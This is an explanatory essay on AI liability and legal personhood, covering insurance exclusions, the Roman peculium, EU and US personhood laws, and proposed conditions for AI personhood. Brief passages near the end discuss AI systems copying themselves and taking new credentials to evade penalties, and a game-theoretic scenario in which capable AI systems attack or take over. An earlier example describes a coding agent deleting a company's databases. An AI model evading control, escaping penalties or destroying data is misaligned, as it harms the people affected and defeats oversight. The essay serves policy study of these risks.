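Armilla launched a policy backed by the Lloyd's of London market in April 2025. Munich Re, which has insured against AI errors since 2018, now offers up to $50 million of cover. The largest developers want billions, but the head of Testudo, another specialist insurer, told the newspaper that cover on that scale does not exist.

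In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, published optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Verisk is considering others for AI agents. The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from the use of AI "by any person or entity", quoted in National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. Some insurers may not use the exclusions they have prepared, and AIG told a regulator it had no immediate plans to. In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called AI exclusions a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere.

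If the robot that hit Tom used a generative model to choose its path, these exclusions might let Quayside's liability insurer refuse to pay. Policies that do mention AI can also leave gaps. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a software company's databases in nine seconds. Cyber policies usually assume an intruder, but this agent had valid credentials. The article adds that a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

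A law that only required "liability insurance" might therefore achieve very little. To work, it would also have to set a minimum amount of cover and stop insurers from relying on AI exclusions when somebody is injured. Some insurers might then leave the market, and a company that could not find cover would have to close. Closure would be a good result if insurers had tested the company's agent and found it dangerous, but a poor one if they were refusing AI businesses without assessing them. Ordinary accidents seem insurable in principle, since Munich Re's $50 million limit is ten times Maya's award.

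Lawmakers could add a fund for victims of uninsured companies, as the European Parliament suggested for robots in 2017. Shavell notes that some American states had similar funds for car accidents. Such a fund pays the victim but gives an uninsured owner no reason to be careful.

### A Roman fund without a new person

None of these rules requires an AI system to be a legal person. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) would keep people responsible and require financial security for the harm their AI systems might do. Other scholars have looked to Roman law for a way to set aside money for an AI agent's dealings without making the agent a legal person.

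Roman law treated slaves as property, so they could not own anything, and nobody could enforce a contract against them. But a master could let an enslaved man manage a fund called a *peculium*, which still belonged to the master. People who traded with him could sue the master, usually only up to the fund's value. *Early elements of the corporate form* points out that Roman law created this limited liability by extending the master's liability up to that value.

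The limit did not always apply. Digital Bytes' *Rome’s 2000-year-old answer to AI liability*, citing the Roman jurist Gaius, explains that a master could owe more than the fund held if he had ordered the transaction or appointed the enslaved man to run a business or a ship. Zwalve's *Callistus's Case* discusses one such dispute. Callistus had made a contract with a slave whose owner refused to pay more than the fund was worth, and in about AD 222 he asked the emperor Alexander Severus whether he could sue for the rest.

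Historians disagree about how closely the *peculium* resembled a company. *Early elements of the corporate form* finds all the main features of a modern corporation, including entity shielding, in businesses run by slaves. *Incomplete Organizations* denies this because the business's creditors did not have first claim to its assets. If that is right, a trader who relied on the fund could lose out to the master's personal creditors. A modern version would need to give the agent's creditors priority over its owner's.

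In SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome*, Andrew Katz explored using the *peculium* for software that makes contracts. Ugo Pagallo later proposed a "digital peculium" for robots. Izumo, in *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, treats Pagallo's idea as an alternative to electronic personhood, which he considers premature. Diana Mocanu of the University of Helsinki would go further and give capable AI systems limited personhood, according to *Legal Personhood Contracts Part 1*. These systems could make binding deals with the assets assigned to them and would be liable up to the value of those assets.

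In *IA*, the Roman law scholar Cursi (2026) rejects basing AI liability on a comparison with Roman slavery, because a slave was a person under a master's power. This is a good reason not to derive an AI system's status from Roman slavery, but it matters less for the narrower proposal to limit certain debts to a separate fund, which lawmakers could defend without the comparison.

A digital *peculium* would suit contracts better than accidents. Nora could give her purchasing software $50,000 and let suppliers check the balance before dealing with the software. But limiting Tom's claim to the fund would leave him no better off than if he sued an undercapitalised company. Roman law did not limit injury claims to the *peculium*. A master whose slave injured someone had to pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim.

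The Roman rules would have been stricter with Nora than modern company law is, even for contracts. She appointed the software to run the whole delivery business, so she could have owed its suppliers more than the fund contained.

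## Do laws that refuse AI personhood keep people answerable?

Lawmakers can require capital and insurance without making an AI system a legal person. Some American states have gone further and passed non-personhood statutes, which bar AI from being a legal person. The European Union considered granting AI legal personhood but dropped the idea.

### Europe's electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose liability rules for robots. Parliament's options included requiring owners or makers to buy insurance, as drivers do, and creating a fund to compensate people injured by uninsured robots. Makers, owners and users who paid into a fund or bought insurance might get limited liability in return. The option that drew the most attention, quoted in Ehrett's *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026),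 was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

Parliament was mainly concerned with paying victims, but it left open how much money would be available to pay claims for each robot. Limiting the liability of everyone who contributed to the fund would also have created a new liability shield. Tom would have recovered his $400,000 only if the fund or the insurance policy was large enough.

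In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics published an open letter against electronic personhood. They thought Parliament had overrated what robots could do. They also argued that a status modelled on human beings would bring human rights, and that companies were a poor model because people direct them. Bayern's memberless LLC weakens that last argument.

In November 2019, a group of liability experts appointed by the Commission gave a more practical reason. They concluded that existing persons are generally responsible for the risks AI creates, and that giving those persons new duties would work better than creating a new kind of person. Victims could in effect recover only the assets somebody had given the electronic person, so they would try to pierce the "electronic veil" to reach the people behind it. Walkovszky had faced much the same problem with a taxi company.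 The experts instead recommended making the operators of some risky technologies, such as robots in public spaces, liable even if they were not at fault.

In October 2020, Parliament changed its position and asked the Commission to start from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality. It proposed that operators of high-risk systems carry insurance and pay for harm regardless of fault, with liability for death or injury capped at €2 million. If delivery robots counted as high-risk and we treat a euro as a dollar, Tom could have recovered his full award, but Maya only $2 million of her $5 million.

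In 2022 the Commission proposed a milder measure, the AI Liability Directive. Claimants would still have had to show that somebody was at fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and could sometimes have presumed that the fault caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, attributes the withdrawal to disagreement among member states and resistance from companies worried about litigation. The directive would have made it easier to sue people and companies without giving AI systems any legal status, although Baeyaert presents its withdrawal as a turn away from electronic personhood.

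### What the new product rules cover

The EU did reform its law on defective products. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether software was a product under the 1985 rules. The new directive covers software and AI systems, whether customers download them, use them online or buy them inside a robot. It excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a business.

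A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anybody was careless. If a manufacturer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court will presume a defect. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proving it excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that their updates introduce after the sale. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can usually sue the importer.

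Suppose Quayside operated in Berlin with new robots. If a defect in the navigation software caused the accident, Tom could sue both the robot's manufacturer and the software company, and Quayside's lack of money would matter much less. If the software worked properly and Quayside had set the speed too high, he would probably have only Quayside to sue. The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, but it lets member states set up funds for victims whose defendants are insolvent. It therefore keeps part of Parliament's 2017 list without creating a new legal person.

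### Four American laws, two of them outright bans

Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, counted four states with laws against AI personhood as of September 2026: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Legislators had introduced bills to ban it in 12 states since 2022.

In 2022, Idaho passed the first law refusing personhood to AI. It provides that "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood" in the state, and applies the same rule to "environmental elements". Utah's 2024 statute is broader. A governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, land, bodies of water and other listed things, including the weather (Utah Legislature, 2024). The definition of a governmental entity in Counsel Stack's *Utah Code Ann. § 63G-32-101* (2026) includes courts and the Legislature.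 But one legislature cannot bind the next, so Utah's could lift the ban by passing another ordinary statute.

North Dakota and Tennessee only changed definitions. Liebman (2026) explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that North Dakota's 2023 bill began as a prohibition, but legislators replaced it with a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's code. Tennessee's law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any machine from the meaning of "person" in its code, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*. The Tennessee bill became law in April 2026, although an article from June listed it as still pending.

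| State | Status | Effect on AI as a legal person | Rule on AI managers | Rule on who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Bars personhood | None | None |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Defines "person" | None | None |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Bars granting or recognising personhood | None | None |
| Tennessee | Law since 2026 | Excludes AI from "person" | None | None |
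| Oklahoma | Bill stalled in the Senate, 2026 | Would bar personhood | None | None |
| Missouri | House bill died, 2026 | Would bar personhood | Would void their appointment | Deployer or user |

Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2, but the bill got no further, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). The Missouri House bill died when the legislature adjourned, according to the bill tracker Ungovr. A similar bill is pending in Ohio, but Trau (2026) reported in November, in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, that legislators trying to pass AI rules before a December deadline would probably miss it. In Kentucky, state representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, is preparing a bill for the 2027 session.

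### Stopping companies from blaming AI

Several sponsors say they want to prevent companies from blaming their software. Cody Maynard, the Republican behind Oklahoma's bill, said it was critical to declare that AI is not a person so that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). He gave the example of a driverless-car company that blames its technology for a crash. Camuel's bill would similarly confirm that nobody can use AI as a shield from criminal liability, James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

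Maynard's bill would have done little about his example. According to BillTrack50's summary, it denied personhood to AI, animals, objects and environmental elements, and preserved the status of existing companies. It apparently had no rule on who pays after a crash, so a court would have applied the same negligence and product liability law with or without it. Camuel's proposal would also add little. A person who tells software to commit a fraud is already guilty, because the software is only her tool. Cases where a program breaks the law without being told to are harder, but declaring that AI is not a person would not help prosecutors prove that anybody intended the crime.

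Companies can also try to blame software where no law mentions AI personhood. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about its bereavement discount. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the British Columbia tribunal, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page of its website, but Rivers answered that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

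A statute like Idaho's would have let Rivers dismiss the separate-entity argument in a sentence. Moffatt would still have had to prove that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it had been careless, and that he had reasonably relied on what the chatbot told him. The airline would probably have lost even if the chatbot had been a legal person, because human clerks are legal persons and an airline still has to answer for what they tell customers at work. Personhood becomes dangerous to claimants when it comes with a liability shield, or when a business can plausibly argue that the AI was acting for itself.

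*Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) describes a California law that deals with blame-shifting more directly, by forbidding defendants in civil cases to argue that their AI acted autonomously. The law applies to companies that develop AI as well as those that use it, and neither grants nor refuses AI personhood. Under this law, Quayside could not defeat Tom's claim by saying that the robot had chosen its own path. Quayside could still dispute that it had been careless, and the law would not provide it with money to pay damages.

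A state law on personhood also cannot block a constitutional defence. Ehrett describes a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI by the family of a teenager who killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protects speech whatever its source. This defence did not require the chatbot to be a person, because the company could rely on its own rights and on those of its users. In May 2025 the judge declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

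### What Missouri's bill would have changed

The *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, a bill in the Missouri House of Representatives, went much further than the enacted laws. It would have made the "deployer or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for any harm from an AI system, and voided any attempt to shift blame solely onto the system.

The bill counted any person or company that creates, controls or operates an AI system as a deployer. Nora controls Quayside's software, so Tom could have argued that she was a deployer and had to pay from her own savings. Nora could have answered that only Quayside deployed the robots. The bill did not settle who was right, although that would have decided whether Tom recovered his money. A Missouri Chamber of Commerce representative told senators that the definitions in a similar Senate bill were unclear enough to invite lawsuits,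 according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026).

The House bill would also have protected businesses that followed Missouri's standards for managing AI risk or, if there were none, a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. These businesses would not have faced punitive damages or criminal liability, even for gross negligence, though victims could still have claimed ordinary compensation. The federal framework is voluntary guidance that sets no threshold for compliance, so a careless company might have been able to show that it had complied. The bill was meant to keep companies accountable, but this provision would have given some of them a new defence.

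### Companies that software manages

None of the four enacted laws forbids software to run a company. Alexander and Caviola note that the laws leave open whether a nonperson can run a corporation. In a 2024 article that Liebman cites, Linda Halsey argued that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the personhood of AI-run corporations. But a court could avoid the conflict by denying personhood to the software and leaving the company's status unchanged.

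The sponsors of Tennessee's law complained that companies had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). The law might stop a robot from formally holding a post that the state's code reserves for a "person", but a company could still give a robot the title and have a human director approve whatever the robot recommends.

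Missouri's bill voided the appointment of an AI system as an officer, director, manager "or similar role". Nora could have made herself the manager and approved the program's decisions without reading them. A court might have found that the program was still serving in a similar role, but the bill set no penalty.

Voiding the appointment might even have hurt people who dealt with the company. Suppose Quayside's AI manager ordered $30,000 of batteries and Quayside then refused to pay because the manager's appointment was void. The supplier could rely on the ordinary rule of apparent authority and argue that Quayside had led him to believe the program could act for it. A court would probably agree, but he would not have needed to argue the point if the bill had included a sentence protecting such contracts.

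### Would other states have to recognise a Delaware AIC?

Delaware has not yet enacted its AIC bill, so no court has had to decide whether a state with a ban must accept such a company. States usually recognise companies formed elsewhere, which would favour the AIC. Idaho and Utah have adopted versions of the model LLC law, under which the law of the state where an LLC was formed governs its members' liability for its debts. Neither state can refuse to register an outside LLC merely because the law where it was formed differs from its own. But an AIC would be a new kind of entity, and a court might decide that these rules do not cover it.

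The US Constitution leaves states some freedom to refuse recognition to legal persons created by other states. In *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839), the Supreme Court treated recognition of another state's corporation as a courtesy that a state could withhold if recognition conflicted with its own policy. Later decisions stopped states from shutting out companies engaged in interstate trade. In *Allenberg Cotton Co. v. Pittman* (1974), for example, the Court held that Mississippi could not close its courts to a Tennessee cotton merchant that had failed to register in Mississippi. States must also generally enforce the final judgments of Delaware's courts, even if they oppose the law on which a judgment rests.

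Utah's statute gives a court more reason than Idaho's to refuse to recognise personhood that Delaware would have granted, because it forbids courts to recognise AI personhood as well as to grant it. Idaho's forbids granting it "in the state of Idaho". The Idaho text in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023) also preserves the status of business entities that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022, which covers LLCs but not AICs, because AICs did not exist by then.

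This matters only if an AIC counts as "artificial intelligence". It probably does not, because it would be a company with a human or corporate owner, and its AI agent would still be software without rights. But a judge who thought the legislature meant to keep AI out of commerce might disagree.

Refusing to treat an AIC as a person could help the people it injures. Suppose Quayside AIC has $400,000, its owner Holdings has $20 million, and one of Quayside's robots injures Maya in Utah, causing $5 million in damages. If the court refused to treat Quayside as a person, it would probably treat Holdings as having run the robots itself. Maya could then collect the full $5 million. Holdings' own limited liability would still protect Nora's savings.

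Businesses might be reluctant to use AICs outside Delaware because other states might not honor the shield. LLCs once had the same problem. Wyoming created the first American LLC in 1977, and for years lawyers could not be sure that other states would respect its members' limited liability. Most businesses avoided LLCs until their own states passed LLC statutes.

### The critics' case

Many critics object that the bans cover too much and rest on weak reasoning, and Liebman's account of the Idaho hearings supports this objection. The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, said the farming industry had brought the issue to her because it feared that animal personhood would interfere with its business. She conceded that nobody was causing such problems in Idaho. Asked for examples from elsewhere, she described an orangutan that had supposedly brought its personhood to Florida and a planned Texas brothel that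 would have given its robots workers' rights. Her first draft, which she had to replace within days, denied personhood to "animals", a category that includes human beings, and had no exception for companies.

Utah's ban also rules out legal personhood for the Great Salt Lake. Liebman cites a Utah survey in which 60% of respondents supported protecting the lake through a rights-of-nature approach. New Zealand's river settlement shows that a legislature can make a natural feature a legal person and still specify who acts for it. A state could keep AI companies accountable without ruling out personhood for a lake.

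The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates on behalf of animals, is challenging the Utah law in court. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the law is vague and unconstitutional. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) describes the challenge as based on the separation of powers and reports that the case was still pending in June.

The Regulatory Review also objects that these laws settle the question of AI personhood permanently. It suggests that they expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific finding about AI trigger a review. "Permanently" is too strong, since a legislature can repeal a statute at any time, though it may have little reason to return to the subject. The objection is more persuasive against the Missouri and Ohio bills, which would also declare that AI systems lack consciousness.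 Courts order companies to pay damages even though companies are not conscious, so this declaration would do nothing for accountability.

Alexander and Caviola worry that a ban on AI personhood could stop states from later giving advanced AI agents a limited legal status to make them respond to penalties. They do not think today's language models should be legal persons.

Kalantry interviewed Utah's sponsor and corresponded with Idaho's, Nichols, and concluded that both states treat human genetics as the test of personhood. This test cannot explain why companies qualify as persons. An Idaho senator had raised the same inconsistency in 2022, and Nichols replied only that her bill would not affect companies.

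Even so, Kalantry opposes AI personhood because victims might be able to sue only the AI, and not a developer with far more money. That would happen only if the law also shielded the developer, but it is a much better reason for a ban than genetics. The same concern applies to companies that follow software's decisions and hold almost no money, which all four states still allow.

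## What conditions should an AI system meet before it is made a legal person?

Banning AI personhood does not get Tom his money, and granting it might not either. Lawmakers who want to grant it need a reason, because the conditions depend on the reason. Chesterman distinguishes instrumental reasons from inherent ones. An instrumental reason is that the status would be useful to other people, as when a company can sign a lease in its own name. An inherent reason is that the entity deserves the status for its own sake, as human beings do.

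The inherent case for personhood depends largely on consciousness. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), Hoel and Aguirre argue that only a conscious being could deserve rights like ours, and that today's neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of how they are built. They think even a conscious AI system might not qualify, partly because the leading systems work in swarms. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), Hoel nevertheless expects a strong push for AI personhood soon, including from AI systems themselves. In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024), the former judge Katherine Forrest calls legal personhood a flexible and political concept, and expects judges to face hard ethical questions about extending it.

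A company's legal status would not suit a being with moral claims. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) contrast the "fictional" personhood of companies with the legal identity of human beings. The law creates a company for its own purposes and can dissolve it, but it cannot take away a human being's right to life or freedom from slavery. They think today's AI systems should remain objects in law, but argue that some future systems might need legal identity, because people will want to marry them, free them or leave them money, and a law that treats them as things would become inconsistent.

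A company can be registered without being able to suffer, so the instrumental case for AI personhood doesn't depend on whether AI systems can suffer. But anyone making that case does have to show that AI personhood would not leave people like Tom worse off.

### The main argument against AI personhood

In 2017, after the European Parliament raised the idea of electronic persons, a computer scientist and two legal scholars made an argument that later critics often repeat. Like Dewey, they accept that a legislature can make almost anything a legal person, so they ask whether making an AI system one would serve the purposes of the legal system. They name two: advancing the material interests of the persons the law already recognises, and enforcing sufficiently weighty moral rights and duties. They argue that the law should put humans first when equally weighty rights of humans and machines conflict.

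They next argue that morality does not require AI personhood. People disagree about what gives an entity moral rights, but no plausible test would clearly include the robots of 2017. People can also choose not to build machines that would pass.

The rest of the argument is about the problems that AI personhood would cause. People would use AI persons to avoid the consequences of their own conduct. Courts can sometimes hold those behind a legal person liable, but only if the law lets them, and the creditors of the Tin Council found that English law did not. If no human directs the AI system, there may be nobody else to hold liable. Somebody would have to speak for the system in court, and it would need money to pay damages. The law could make its creator put money in an account, but that money might run out. A bankrupt human can still apologise or go to prison, but the three scholars doubt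 that either would work for a robot. They conclude that AI systems should never become legal persons.

The record of ordinary companies supports the fear that people would use AI legal persons to shield themselves from liability. But that fear is more about limited liability than legal personality, and a legislature could grant personality without limited liability, as Britain did for companies between 1844 and 1855.

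The scholars' claim that nobody could hold an ownerless AI system to account is weaker, because they accept that very careful planning might produce a way to do it. This is a reason to delay personhood until such a plan exists rather than rule it out permanently.

### What it would take to hold an AI system to account

Argentina's government thinks existing penalties would be enough to hold AI-run companies accountable. In June 2026 President Javier Milei proposed a "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots would own and run. It could have human shareholders but would not need them. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that he had already sent a draft bill to Congress. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that no human would be accountable for such a company, and that prison means nothing to a machine. Milei replied that the authorities could fine the company, disable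 it, seize its assets or dissolve it.

Whether Milei is right depends on what the penalty is supposed to achieve. To compensate Tom, the company needs to have money, but it doesn't need to mind losing it. None of Milei's penalties puts money into the company, so the law would also need capital or insurance rules. To deal with the account running out, the law could make the system stop work whenever its funds or insurance fall below a set amount. Finding somebody to speak for the company in court is easier still. A Hindu idol has a manager who does this, and the law could require an AI company to keep paying a lawyer to do it.

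Stopping a dangerous system is harder than dissolving a company. Dissolution ends the company's power to make contracts, but the software keeps running until somebody switches off the computers. If those computers are abroad, or the company has hidden them, a court order may not stop the software.

Deterrence is the most doubtful condition. Harari is right that an AI system cannot be sent to prison, but neither can a company, and fines still influence companies because their owners and managers dislike losing money. If a company had no owners and was run by software, a fine would influence it only if the software acted to avoid losing money.

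The 2017 argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its original one. A legislature should not create an AI person until it has decided where the money for victims will come from, who will appear in court, and who can switch the system off.

### The conditions scholars have proposed

*Legal Personality of Robots, Corporations, Idols and Chimpanzees* (Solaiman, 2017) proposes that a legal person must be able to know and exercise its rights, and must be subject to the sanctions the law ordinarily applies to humans. *Appropriateness and Feasibility of Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (Zevenbergen, Finlayson and colleagues, 2018) gives a longer list of conditions. The table compares both sets with the conditions American judges have mentioned most often, and shows whether an ordinary company would meet each one.

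| Source | Condition | Does an ordinary company meet it? | Does an AI agent meet it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solaiman | Knows and exercises its rights | Only through people | Partly, since it can describe rights but has none of its own |
| Solaiman | Can receive the sanctions humans receive | Fines, but not prison | No, since it owns nothing |
| Zevenbergen and colleagues | Technological: people can tell where the system begins and ends | Yes, because the law defines it | Often not |
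| Zevenbergen and colleagues | Economic: lawmakers know who gains and have accounted for the harm to others | Nobody checks this company by company | Not yet |
| Zevenbergen and colleagues | Legal: evidence shows that current law is not enough, and safeguards prevent abuse | Legislatures decided this long ago | Disputed |
| Zevenbergen and colleagues | Moral: can suffer in some form and reason about its own existence and duties | Only in a stretched sense | Disputed |
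| Zevenbergen and colleagues | Social: named in the paper's summary but not developed | Unclear | Unclear |
| American courts | A statute makes it a person, expressly or by implication | Yes | No |
| American courts | Can sue and be sued | Yes | No |

Solaiman's requirements would exclude infants, as would the New York court's reasoning about chimpanzees. Zevenbergen and colleagues count financial loss as a kind of suffering so that companies can meet their moral condition, but an AI system with a bank account might then meet it too. The condition makes more sense for a status based on moral claims than for one based on usefulness.

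Their legal condition is the most helpful, because it requires supporters of AI personhood to show what existing law cannot do. Zevenbergen and colleagues list several existing options. Courts could hold makers liable for defective AI products without proof of carelessness. They could treat some uses of AI as so hazardous that the user pays for any harm. They could also make owners liable for an AI system as they are for an animal, or as employers are for their staff. Under any of these, Tom could at least sometimes sue someone with money. Personhood might instead let producers pass liability to the machine, which would give them less reason to test it.

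The two conditions from American courts come from a 2021 survey of US case law, which Alexander and colleagues cite as evidence that judges offer little support for extending company-style personhood. The researcher searched decisions going back to 1809 for terms such as "legal person" and "juridical entities", excluded disputes about biological persons, and sorted the judges' reasons in the remaining 53 cases into 32 conditions. About 47% of the cases relied on a statute that made the entity a person, 40% on its capacity to sue and be sued, and 15% on a statute that implied it was a person. Some judges also asked whether the entity consisted of individual people, which an AI system does not. Judges raised autonomy, which scholars often treat as central, in only one of the 53 cases. The researcher concluded that existing law prevents courts from making AI systems persons, and that legislators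 should hesitate before doing so.

The survey shows how judges have talked about personhood, but not what an AI system should have to prove. It notes that some of the judges' reasons are circular. An entity can sue because it is a person, so its ability to sue can hardly explain why it became one. The cases were also about older kinds of entity, such as companies. The most useful finding is that judges usually look to a statute, so any conditions for AI personhood would probably have to come from a legislature.

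Nadia Banteka, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that more autonomous AI systems should get a narrower set of rights and duties, according to *Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, a forum post about her later work. Their developers would remain liable. The post gives the example of an attack on a power grid. If greater autonomy gave an AI system a form of personhood that shielded its developer, the developer might be liable for a chatbot that told somebody how to cut off the power, but not for a more advanced system that did it unprompted. Developers would then have a reason to release the more dangerous product. The post objects that Banteka's approach does not settle who pays if the developer is bankrupt, dead or unknown, or is itself an AI system.

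### Copies and updates

Most of these conditions assume that people can identify the AI system. Suppose a state made the software that steers Quayside's robots a legal person called Pilot. If Pilot were the model, the file that many businesses use, a court might pay Tom with money that Pilot had earned for a hospital in another city. If Pilot were instead one running copy of the model, Nora could shut it down after the accident and start another, leaving Tom with a claim against a program that no longer ran.

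Alexander and colleagues point out that even a single copy may run on servers in several countries, and that developers keep updating their models. It is hard to tell whether an updated model is the same individual that has learned something new or a different individual. In their view, one advantage of company-style personhood is that the law can avoid this puzzle by stipulating which software, hardware and outputs belong to the legal person.

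Pilot could therefore be an entry in a register, with its own bank account and a list of the software it uses. Nora could not then escape the debt by starting a new copy, since the money would stay in Pilot's account. But Pilot would then be much like a company, and the software would be one of the things it used.

Pilot should still owe Tom after an update, just as a company that replaces all its directors still owes its earlier debts. But Pilot's permission to steer robots should not carry over so easily, because a test of last month's software may be weak evidence about this month's. A legislature could require a new test after any significant change. It would have to define "significant", and it would need the model's provider to report changes that Nora might not notice.

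### Starting with one narrow job

Lawrence Solum took a more modest approach in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), which asks whether an AI system could be a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. He imagined this happening in stages. At first a program advises a human trustee on investments. Later the trustee follows its advice so regularly that she does little except sign the papers. Finally, someone setting up a new trust appoints the program instead of a human.

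Solum considered two main objections. The first was that the program could not compensate anyone or be punished if it broke its duties, and he answered that insurance could provide the compensation. The second was that it could not exercise judgment when something unexpected happened, and he suggested that the trust could limit the program's role and refer difficult questions to a human.

An AI trustee is a more promising candidate for legal personhood than a robot delivery company because its possible losses are easier to estimate. A program that may only invest a $200,000 trust fund, without borrowing, can lose at most about $200,000, so an insurer can price the risk. The people at risk are mainly the trust's own beneficiaries, whereas a robot delivery company could injure any number of strangers, and nobody knows in advance how badly. A cautious legislature might therefore start with jobs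 in which the worst likely loss is known and fully insured.

Somebody would have to be available for the difficult questions, and the trustee could be that person. Chesterman suggests that the law could recognise some AI systems as able to act for others in fields such as trading or logistics, but never in their own name. People would remain liable for what the systems did. American law already accepts contracts that software makes for its users, under statutes such as the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, so an AI system can do much business without being a legal person.

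### AI systems without owners

Liability is harder to assign when an AI system has no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, considers a hypothetical program that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. Like Kurki, Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties, but they put more emphasis on separating them. An AI system might be able to make contracts and face penalties without being able to vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

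One proposal for ownerless systems resembles the arrest of ships. Some AI systems would have to register before doing business, and a court could then seize a system's money or revoke its registration. Companies that supply AI models could refuse to serve unregistered systems, so losing its registration would make it harder for a system to operate.

Software can escape a penalty in ways that a ship cannot. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as some business owners abandon an indebted company and start again under a new name. They suggest two broad remedies. One is to give each system a permanent identity that nobody can transfer, along with money that it forfeits if it breaks the rules. The other is to let a system operate only under recognised supervisors, who would share the penalty if it did harm.

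Copying the software would not copy the registration, so this plan handles copying better than one that identifies a legal person with a piece of software. It depends on customers, banks and model suppliers checking the register. Anyone can run a freely downloadable model without asking a supplier, so an unregistered system might survive on business from people who do not care. Revoking the registration would also not pay Tom, who would depend on the forfeited deposit being large enough.

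Personhood may not be necessary even here because, as Alexander and colleagues note, courts can act against a ship without making it a person. A state could put an official in charge of an abandoned AI system, much as the Crown takes over a struck-off company's property. The official could pay claims from the system's accounts and shut it down. Leibo and colleagues doubt that requiring every system to have a human owner or guardian would be enough, because owners die and some hide. An official could take over in both cases if she could find the system, but enforcing their plan would also require finding it.

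### Giving an AI system something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026) would grant AI systems rights for a different reason, to protect humans. They consider future systems that are as capable as people and have goals that conflict with ours. They argue that under present law, humans and these systems would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

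Suppose, as an invented example, that peace is worth 3 to each side. A surprise attack gives the attacker 5 and the victim 0, and if both attack, each gets 1. Attacking then gives a side 5 instead of 3 if the other stays peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1 each.

Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, Salib argues that these rights would make AI systems less likely to try to take over. Suppose the rights allow trade that raises the value of peace to each side from 3 to 7 for as long as peace lasts. Peace is then better than a surprise attack, which is worth 5. However, a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking (1) than by not attacking (0). Trade therefore makes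 peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because each side must also expect the other to keep the peace.

Property also makes fines possible. In Leibo and colleagues' summary of the argument, an AI system without property has nothing to lose. But a fine deters the system only if it values its property more than what it would gain by breaking the law, and a program with a single task to finish might not.

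Copying and updates are a problem for this proposal too. If a thousand copies of a system made the same bargain, one copy might break it while the others kept it, and people would have to decide which to penalise. An update could also replace a system that valued trade with one that did not. The argument therefore works best for systems with stable goals and a clear identity. Developers would have to demonstrate both before a legislature relied on the argument.

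Owning property gives an AI system less reason to cooperate and keep the peace if a government can take that property whenever it likes, but courts need to be able to take it to pay victims. The law handles this conflict for humans by letting courts seize property only after a fair hearing, and it could probably do the same for AI systems.

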